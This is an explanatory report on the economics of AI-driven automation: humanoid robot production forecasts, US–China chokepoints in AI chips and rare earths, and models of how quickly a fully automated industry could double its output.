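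Epoch based its estimate of the factory space needed to build humanoids on RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory in the United States, which is meant to produce 10,000 robots a year. Epoch assumed it would reach 60% of that output, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the rate at car factories. At that rate, producing 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

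RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate is based more on the comparison with car factories than on experience with humanoids. The number of workers is even less certain. Based on battery and car plants, Epoch assumes that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run the factories. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and if the 20 factories had as many workers per square foot, they would need almost 800,000. A large humanoid factory should need fewer workers per robot, but nobody has run one yet.

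### What happened in past emergencies

Wars show how fast manufacturers can expand when a government will buy everything they make. Epoch AI compared yearly growth in production before and after six sudden increases in demand. A figure of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column shows growth after the increase in demand divided by growth before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
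|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch concludes that a surge in demand could multiply production's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This range covers the cases of planes, tanks and shells but excludes the two extremes, rubber and drones. Production of quadruped robots currently doubles every ten months, which means it grows 2.3-fold a year. A surge within Epoch's range would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, shortening the doubling time to between about seven and about five months.

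At one extreme, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, even with government funding. At the other, drone makers could start in small workshops, and they eventually produced more than 2 million drones a year. Humanoids are harder to build in workshops than small drones are, so their makers would probably have to wait for factories.

A robot that can replace a worker cheaply would create demand unlike any in the world wars or the war in Ukraine. Private investors might pay for a faster expansion than any in the table. But they cannot order car companies to stop making cars and build robots, as governments at war could order them to build tanks.

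### How many robots could the world make in 2030?

Epoch AI imagines that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If production then grew as fast as the wartime cases suggest, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Epoch's final estimates for humanoids are lower because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and reducer makers would also need time to expand.

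| Yearly production at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The starting point of 200,000 humanoids looks reasonable. Companies shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that rate would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 if it doubled every ten months.

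The much bigger assumption is that robots will become that capable by then. Market researchers who do not assume this expect far fewer humanoids in 2030. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million, and IDC forecasts more than 750,000, about half of Epoch's lowest figure. Epoch also assumes that money is unlimited and that the engineers and workers are ordinary humans. It leaves out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production once there were enough of them.

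Even if factories made 10 million humanoids a year, robots would replace human labour slowly at first. At that rate, adding the equivalent of a billion workers would take a century if each robot did the work of one person, or 33 years if each did the work of three because it never had to sleep. Robots could change the balance of economic power much sooner only if production kept growing quickly after 2030.

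### What China's lead is worth

In 2025 the world's humanoid makers earned about $440 million, according to IDC. The American hyperscalers spent that much on buildings and equipment every six hours in early 2026. China's dominance of the humanoid market therefore gives it very little income or influence today.

Humanoid robots also do little of the work that would increase productive capacity. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19% served or guided customers. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. The world's factories were installing roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses of humanoids at over 70%, but "commercial" may well include shops and theme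 parks. One of AgiBot's largest customers is a theme park near Macau, which had more than 300 AgiBot robots in September and expected to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. In December Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as a test of whether the robots work.

China's manufacturing lead would matter far more if robots suddenly became useful. Suppose China and the United States both started building robot factories that day, and China's opened after 9 months and America's after 24. If Chinese production then doubled every 9 months, it would more than triple before the first new American factory opened. China would also start with more robot makers, more parts suppliers and the world's largest car industry, whose factories it could convert.

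American companies could avoid most of the delay by converting their own car plants. They could buy reducers from Japan, though Japanese suppliers would have to expand and would have many other customers. Matching Chinese prices would be harder. Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges, with the cheapest at about $1,600. American manufacturers might therefore need tariffs or government contracts to survive until they were large enough to compete.

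Software could matter more than factories. Smart Analytics Global considers Western companies ahead in robot software and AI. A capable robot can be worth more than several that are mostly used for dancing. Luo Jianlan, the chief scientist at AgiBot, argues that the advantage will go to whoever has the most robots in use, because these collect the data needed to train better models. This is plausible for robots that work in factories, but less so for those that perform in shows, because they collect little data on tasks such as assembling a gearbox.

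China therefore leads in humanoids by perhaps one or two years, but large-scale competition may not begin soon. Other countries could shorten that lead by building factories and reducer plants now, but those factories would have few customers until robots can do more. Chinese companies have the same problem. Smart Analytics Global expects some to fail or merge from 2027 because they expanded before anyone had shown there was enough demand.

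## How much power has control of a scarce input given so far?

China leads in robots and the United States in chips, but both industries depend on inputs that only a few suppliers can provide. Each government has restricted exports that the other needs. American chip controls aim mainly to slow China's AI industry, and after four years China's leading AI chip company still produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. China has used its rare earth controls more for bargaining. The controls it imposed in 2025 stopped production at car factories abroad within weeks, and the United States made concessions within months.

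### How dependence becomes leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argue that most connections in many economic networks come to run through a few hubs. This challenges the common view that globalisation spreads power out because so many countries and companies trade with one another. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it. It can also deny an adversary access, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. In both cases, what the United States could do depended on how far its jurisdiction reached and whether it had suitable institutions at home.

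*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a way to gain a bargaining advantage. But a government can also benefit from delaying a rival, even if the rival concedes nothing.

An input is a chokepoint when it has few suppliers and cannot be replaced quickly. To gain leverage from a chokepoint, a government must also be able to make both domestic and foreign companies comply, and to bear the lost sales and any retaliation.

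### The steps in making an AI chip

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs the processor. A chip factory uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, and finer lines allow more transistors (tiny switches) in the same area. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can print the finest lines in a single pass. Older machines use light with a longer wavelength, so they must expose the same layer several times to print lines that fine, which is slower and costs more. The finished processor goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

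| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can restrict it | China's closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (about two-thirds of AI compute sold), Google (nearly a fifth) | United States | Huawei |
| EUV machines | ASML (all of them) | Netherlands, United States | Older machines |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (usually put at about 90%) | Taiwan, United States | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (nearly all) | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC |

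The American government can restrict foreign companies in this chain because they use American parts, tools or software. It still needs help from allies, since a Dutch or Korean company answers first to its own government.

The lack of EUV machines limits Chinese chips in two ways. SMIC, China's leading chip factory company, can fit 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC can fit 224 million, according to Epoch AI (2026) in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*. SMIC also spoils more chips. This is probably why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, where its predecessor used two of 665. The chance that a piece has no defects falls exponentially with its area. If a wafer had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, the proportion of working pieces would be

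e^(−0.2 × 6.65) = 26% at the larger size and e^(−0.2 × 4) = 45% at the smaller.

Most suppliers in the chip supply chain are American or based in U.S. allies or other friendly countries. Epoch AI used input-output tables to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

### Chinese chip output under the controls

The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions to certain kinds of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan joined it in restricting sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

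Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so their combined computing power will equal that of 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei's. Even if we take the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

Much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in during 2025, and about 80,000 use HBM smuggled since. The remaining 240,000 or so use Chinese-made HBM.

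Huawei may not be able to make even this many AI chips, because they need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, is reportedly only testing production of a recent type of HBM. The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Huawei will soon need CXMT to produce it in volume or smugglers to bring in much more.

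If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its compute output would depend on how much usable HBM it had and how much compute it could pair with each gigabyte. Epoch estimates Nvidia's advantage in each:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first number in each line is Nvidia's advantage in usable memory, and the second is its advantage in compute per gigabyte. China closes most of the memory gap by 2028 but falls further behind on processors because it lacks EUV machines. Replacing one scarce input would therefore help less than it seems, since another would then limit production.

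Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could get at home in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would still be a lot of compute, since the whole world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Export controls may therefore keep China far behind for years without permanently denying it any particular capability.

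Prices also suggest that Chinese chips are scarce. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Chinese companies that buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the grey market typically pay several times the price elsewhere. HBM is also scarce worldwide, so the controls explain only part of the increase.

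### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to measure than the effect on chips. The clearest case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Chinese developers have continued to release leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some developers may have trained these models on chips that the United States bars China from buying. Researchers found numerical patterns in several of the models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (2026). The patterns cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

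Trade records point to some smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

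The American licensing rule of November 2026 covers such data centres and can also apply to chips already installed in them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips mattered a good deal. It is too early to know how well the US can enforce the rule.

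Critics think the controls will weaken the United States in the long run. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* notes that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by its chips' rated speed. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028.

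As critics of the export controls say, Chinese companies now have a strong reason to buy from one another. But China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and the United States had already cut off Huawei in 2019, so the recent controls cannot explain all of China's effort to build one. Huawei could also replace Nvidia within China without catching up with Nvidia, because the Chinese market is short of chips and Huawei could lead it while making very few by world standards.

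Restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China are less disputed than restrictions on selling chips. Unlike a chip, which adds to China's compute once, a machine lets China make chips for years. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, opposes broad bans on selling chips but supports the restrictions on EUV machines, which it calls a significant chokepoint in the near term. IFP, which wants to keep the best chips from China as well, credits the machine restrictions with preventing Huawei from producing at scale.

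### Sales that the US allowed and China refused

The American government has changed its mind several times about which chips Nvidia can sell to China. Nvidia introduced the H20, a weaker chip for China, in late 2023 to comply with US export rules. The government blocked it in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much more capable H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that limited sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

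The H200 rules let the US government keep some control. Nvidia could send China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers, and each chip had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), the government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and each could buy up to 75,000 chips. But the companies held off on buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

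By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval for import, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 performs as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so together these chips had about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. China seems willing to give up a lot of compute now to keep its companies from depending on Nvidia again. This was easier while those companies could still rent better chips abroad. The United States cannot gain much by offering China chips it does not want to buy.

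Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200s and related products to China in the quarter to October, but stopped shipping them in November without explaining why.

Losing China has cost Nvidia less than one might expect. China's share of its revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, but its sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on rented chips could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect because other customers were waiting for chips, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. If chips became plentiful, the controls would cost Nvidia more and give it more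 reason to lobby against them.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals used widely in electronics, and some go into the strong magnets in the motors of cars, robots and weapons. China's main advantage is in refining. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets but refined 91%, and its share of finished magnets was even higher, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

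In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, car companies ran short of parts and paused production at some plants (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*). Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan.

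On 9 October China announced much broader rules. A company in Germany, for example, would have needed Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of it. China also planned to refuse licences for military users, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), a Romanian news report. The United States had similarly controlled chips made abroad with American technology.

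Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, three weeks later. The United States lowered its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions on certain Chinese companies to their subsidiaries, according to News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* (2025). China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April. It also agreed to buy American soybeans again.

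China gained real concessions partly by giving up rare earth export controls it had barely begun to apply. It is uncertain how much rare earths contributed, because both countries also wanted tariff relief. But the controls helped make the United States back down, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). They may also have led the United States to loosen its chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that allowing H20 chip sales again was part of the deal on magnets.

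Since then, China's leverage has not stopped the United States from tightening its own controls. The United States announced its rule on rented chips just days before Trump and Xi met in November 2026. China threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders. But it kept its October 2025 rare-earth rules on hold until 10 January 2027, and after the summit it extended the suspension of a separate ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals used in electronics and weapons, until 27 January. The short extensions let China renew the threat of restrictions every few months.

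Other countries have started to build their own supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Lynas, an Australian company, began separating heavy rare earths in Malaysia. The global shares above date from before the controls, so they don't reflect any effect of these efforts. The 2025 figure for gallium is discouraging. China still produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium that year, after banning exports to the United States in December 2024.

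### Japan's experience since 2010

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its coastguard ships near islands both countries claim. Traders soon reported that Chinese rare earths had stopped arriving in Japan, though China denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within days of these reports. But China had also broken off high-level talks and detained four Japanese workers, so rare earths may have had little to do with his release.

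Prices of some rare earths rose about tenfold by the middle of 2011. Japan responded by financing Lynas, supporting recycling and developing products that needed less of the metals. Over the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. China abolished its export quotas after Japan, the United States and the European Union won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2014.

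Lower prices then weakened some of the new suppliers. Molycorp, which had reopened America's main rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Most buyers had little reason to pay extra for secure supplies while Chinese ones were cheap and available, and China continued to do most of the world's refining. Japan again faced Chinese rare-earth restrictions in November 2026 (BOL News, *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, 2026).

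### Why some chokepoints last longer

When a government cuts off a scarce input it controls, it gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. Suppose a carmaker would lose $200 million if its magnets stopped arriving. If it puts the chance of a stoppage at 1% a year, a second supplier is worth up to $2 million a year. After a stoppage, it might raise its estimate to 20%, making the second supplier worth up to $40 million a year. If shipments then resume for several years, the carmaker may lower its estimate again and stop paying for the second supplier.

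Replacing a supplier is also harder if its technology keeps improving. A rare-earth refinery that worked well in 2010 would still be useful today, but a chip factory that was advanced in 2010 could not make a competitive AI chip. TSMC's next two generations of production are due by 2029, and Epoch expects it to keep a roughly twofold lead over SMIC in transistor density. China would need to make its own EUV machines, which Epoch does not expect until after 2030, and then catch up with a company that has used them for years.

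Control of EUV machines and advanced fabrication gives the most lasting power, at least until 2030. Control of HBM gives a large advantage now, but probably a smaller one by 2028 if CXMT can expand as planned. Selling or withholding Nvidia's older chips gives the United States little bargaining power while China refuses to buy them.

China's control of rare earths has given it bargaining power that is strong at first but weakens with repeated use. Each time China halts exports, foreign governments become more willing to pay for refineries that would remain useful for decades. But Japan's experience suggests that efforts to replace Chinese supply can stall once prices fall. How long China keeps its advantage will therefore depend largely on whether those governments keep supporting new suppliers when Chinese rare earths are cheap.

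## How fast could a fully automated industry reproduce itself?

Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated industry could double its output about once a year without any other new technology. The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines. Most economists expect AI to add much less to growth, mainly because they think people will keep doing essential work for decades.

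### The calculation for one good

Imagine an economy that makes only machines, which in turn make more machines. Producing one unit a year takes k units of capital, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year. One unit of capital then produces 1/k units a year, and d of these replace what wore out. If the owners reinvest everything else, the economy grows at the rate

g = 1/k − d

Suppose $1.25 million worth of machines can build $1 million worth of new ones a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 1/1.25 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. New machines start building others at once, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 0.7, or about one year.

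If the owners consume half of what remains after replacements, the growth rate falls to 0.35 and doubling takes two years. Delays slow growth too. If a new machine takes L years to enter service, the economy will be e^(gL) times as large by then and will need a correspondingly larger delivery of machines. The growth rate becomes

g = e^(−gL)/k − d

With a delay of one year, the rate in the example falls from 0.7 to 0.42, and doubling takes 20 months.

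### From one good to 400 industries

A real steel mill needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of those goods need steel. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis records how much of each good every industry buys. Binder uses its tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 398 industries. He adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. The output of every industry must then cover three uses:

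x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of all industries' outputs, Ax the goods they use up in production, Dx the replacements for worn-out capital, and gKx the new capital they need to grow at the rate g. A, D and K are tables with one column for each industry. If there is only one good and making it uses up no materials, this reduces to the formula above. A computer finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g, which is the von Neumann growth rate.

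In the best mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in today's economy. Construction rises from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from less than 1% to 7%.

Capital figures are available only for about 70 broad groups of industries, so Binder assumes that all industries in a group need the same capital per dollar of output. He also leaves out foreign trade. But the results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour, the doubling time ranges from 1 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. The comparison does not include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

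### What robots and compute would cost

In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000. It works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers, who together would cost $280,000 a year. The AI that controls the robot runs in a data centre, as does the AI that replaces office workers.

To estimate how much compute this takes, Binder starts from researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. An eight-chip server performs about 30 times as many. Because people work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server could replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the building and power supply, the server costs as much as those workers earn in two and a half weeks.

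Nobody has yet built a $30,000 robot that can do most manual jobs, and Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000. Binder therefore also calculates growth with costs ten times higher. The table gives his annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| How intensively factories run | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times the central costs |
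|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

Factories without human shifts would probably run day and night. Under central cost estimates, this gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling every 10.6 months. Robots and data centres have little effect on this result because they make up only about 2% of the fast-growing economy's output. The economy mostly produces buildings, machinery and metals.

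### Delays, depletion and consumption

Binder then makes the calculation less favourable, one step at a time. These figures are for factories that run day and night.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and compute at central costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
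| Equipment waits 1 month to enter service, buildings 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The waiting times are averages. If a factory takes a year to build, the first materials used wait the whole year for it to be finished and the last wait only a few days, so the average wait is about six months. Much longer delays would still allow rapid growth. If the average wait were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and industry would double every 18 months.

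Depletion could matter more. If all mining and drilling needed five times as much capital as today, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50, and at 20 times it would fall to 0.17. Most of this effect comes from oil and gas. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil has no simple substitute, and building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the world's oil reserves.

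An economy that grew this much would have to run mainly on electricity. Its growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, but that much storage would not keep factories running through the night. The table therefore probably understates the slowdown after the first couple of doublings. Binder himself expects an economy without fossil fuels to take closer to two years than one to double.

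FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a stronger objection, which is that the world has too little of the resources it now relies on to increase production 30-fold. Binder's figures for oil support this. But they also suggest that industry could double several times before reaching that limit, replacing the scarcest materials as it grew.

Consumption slows growth the most and is the hardest factor to predict. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and consumption would double just as often. Economists' estimates of how willing people are to postpone consumption imply that people would reinvest between half and nearly all of their output at such high returns. But these estimates come from times when returns were a few per cent a year, so they are a weak guide to what people would do if capital could double in a year.

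### Why the first doubling would take several years

Today's economy has plenty of shops, offices and homes but too few machine tools and metal works to grow at its maximum rate. Binder models how quickly this mix could change, using a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

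Machinery can double quickly because it is a small industry today. Electricity takes longer to double because it is a large one and each new power station needs a lot of capital. Demolishing shops and offices for parts would save little time, because most of them are still in use and their steel frames and lifts are poor material for machine tools.

At first, investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction, which would give owners of idle factories a reason to restart them. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during this boom, even though machines could eventually replace these workers.

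The amount people invest at the start has surprisingly little effect on how soon total output doubles. If they put 13% of GDP into automated factories each year, roughly the share that Americans now invest in physical capital, output would double in about five years. If they invested only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. The automated factories would soon build most of their own equipment, so starting small would delay growth by a few years but not change how fast the factories grow afterwards.

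### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder assumes that production methods stay the same, but Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if those methods keep improving. They expect growth to speed up as it goes through three stages, the first of which begins before robots can replace manual workers.

| Step | Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold | Data on differences between workers and firms, plus a guess at what AI could do |
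| Robot factories build robot factories | Doubling in about a year at first | Data on factories and robot prices, assuming full automation |
| Production gets cheaper with experience | Growth rate doubles after 1–5 doublings of the robot stock | Past cost data, mostly from other industries |
| Tiny machines build almost anything | Doubling in days or weeks | Analogy with animals, mainly fruit flies |

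In the AI-directed labour stage, workers might wear phones with cameras so that AI systems could watch their work and tell them how to improve it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and that better management could make firms three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as office workers who lost their jobs to AI moved into manual work. Together these changes would multiply output by 12 (2 × 3 × 2), which they round down to ten. In a Forethought forum summary, they suggest that this increase could happen within a few years.

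This estimate is probably too optimistic. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better locations or equipment, which AI advice would not give other firms. Extra workers would also have to share the same machines. If labour has a weight of 60% in production, for example, four times as much effective labour multiplies output by only 4^0.6, or about 2.3. Even with the threefold gain from better management, output would rise only about sevenfold.

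The estimate for robot factories is better supported. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment, so they need about two years to produce as much as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night and managing them better would cut this to a year or less.

They also consider a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, but savings on human staff bring it back to about a year. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years". Binder had helped suggest the factory calculation to them, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

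Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many. Suppose the cost halves every three doublings, which is about the rate for the whole economy, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The total stays under six years however many doublings there are, so physical limits would have to stop the acceleration before then.

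Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* gives another reason to expect acceleration. In standard models of research and growth, doubling all inputs more than doubles output, because a larger economy also produces more ideas.

So far, however, technological progress has made American industry slower to reproduce itself. With free labour, the industry of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Since 1947, companies have replaced workers with machinery, so they need more capital for each unit of output. This made sense when labour was expensive, but would make less sense if robots were cheap. Binder therefore thinks an automated economy could grow considerably faster than his estimate by changing its production methods. Davidson and Hadshar warn that power plants or other infrastructure would hold back growth if they improved more slowly than robots.

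The idea that doubling times could fall to days comes from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in a few days, which shows that something small with a brain can copy itself that fast. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while a fully automated industry would also have to build mines and chip factories.

Davidson and Hadshar check this by extending the experience curve. They assume that 5% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as had been built. With that many robots, the doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning rate. The last figure is absurd, so the method is unreliable this far beyond the data.

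### Could chips hold it back?

Some readers of Binder's series think the supply of advanced chips would limit growth, because chip factories are complicated and slow to build, and more spending might not speed up construction enough. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for long building times by starting more factories early. He has not studied chip production in detail and accepts that his tables could miss a bottleneck within a larger industry.

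The small cost of chips is weak evidence that they would not be a bottleneck. Magnets are a tiny part of the cost of a car, but car factories stopped when China withheld them. A table of 398 industries cannot show whether ASML could double its output of EUV machines every year.

The speed of reproduction depends heavily on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. In Binder's central case, one chip can replace about 16 people, so the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025 could replace about 325 million. The supply of chips would then be unlikely to delay the industry's first few doublings. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much compute, which is within Carlsmith's range, the same chips could replace only about 3 million people, and chip production would have to grow enormously before robots could do most of the work.

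### Tasks that machines cannot do

Economists raise a broader version of the same objection. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so unlimited output of some tasks cannot make total output unlimited. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) uses computing as an example. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

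Suppose no task can substitute for another, and machines take over a share s of all work at no cost. The workers they replace can move to the remaining tasks, so output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If s is 2%, output rises by only 2%, the gain that Balsinde (2026), summarizing a seminar on Jones and Tonetti's work, gives for making today's software tasks infinitely productive. Binder answers the objection with the case where s is 95% and output rises 20-fold. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

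Binder's answer assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. If the last task were repairing EUV machines, a former cashier would need years of training. But 20-fold growth is more than four doublings, so an economy could become much larger even if some displaced workers never found new jobs.

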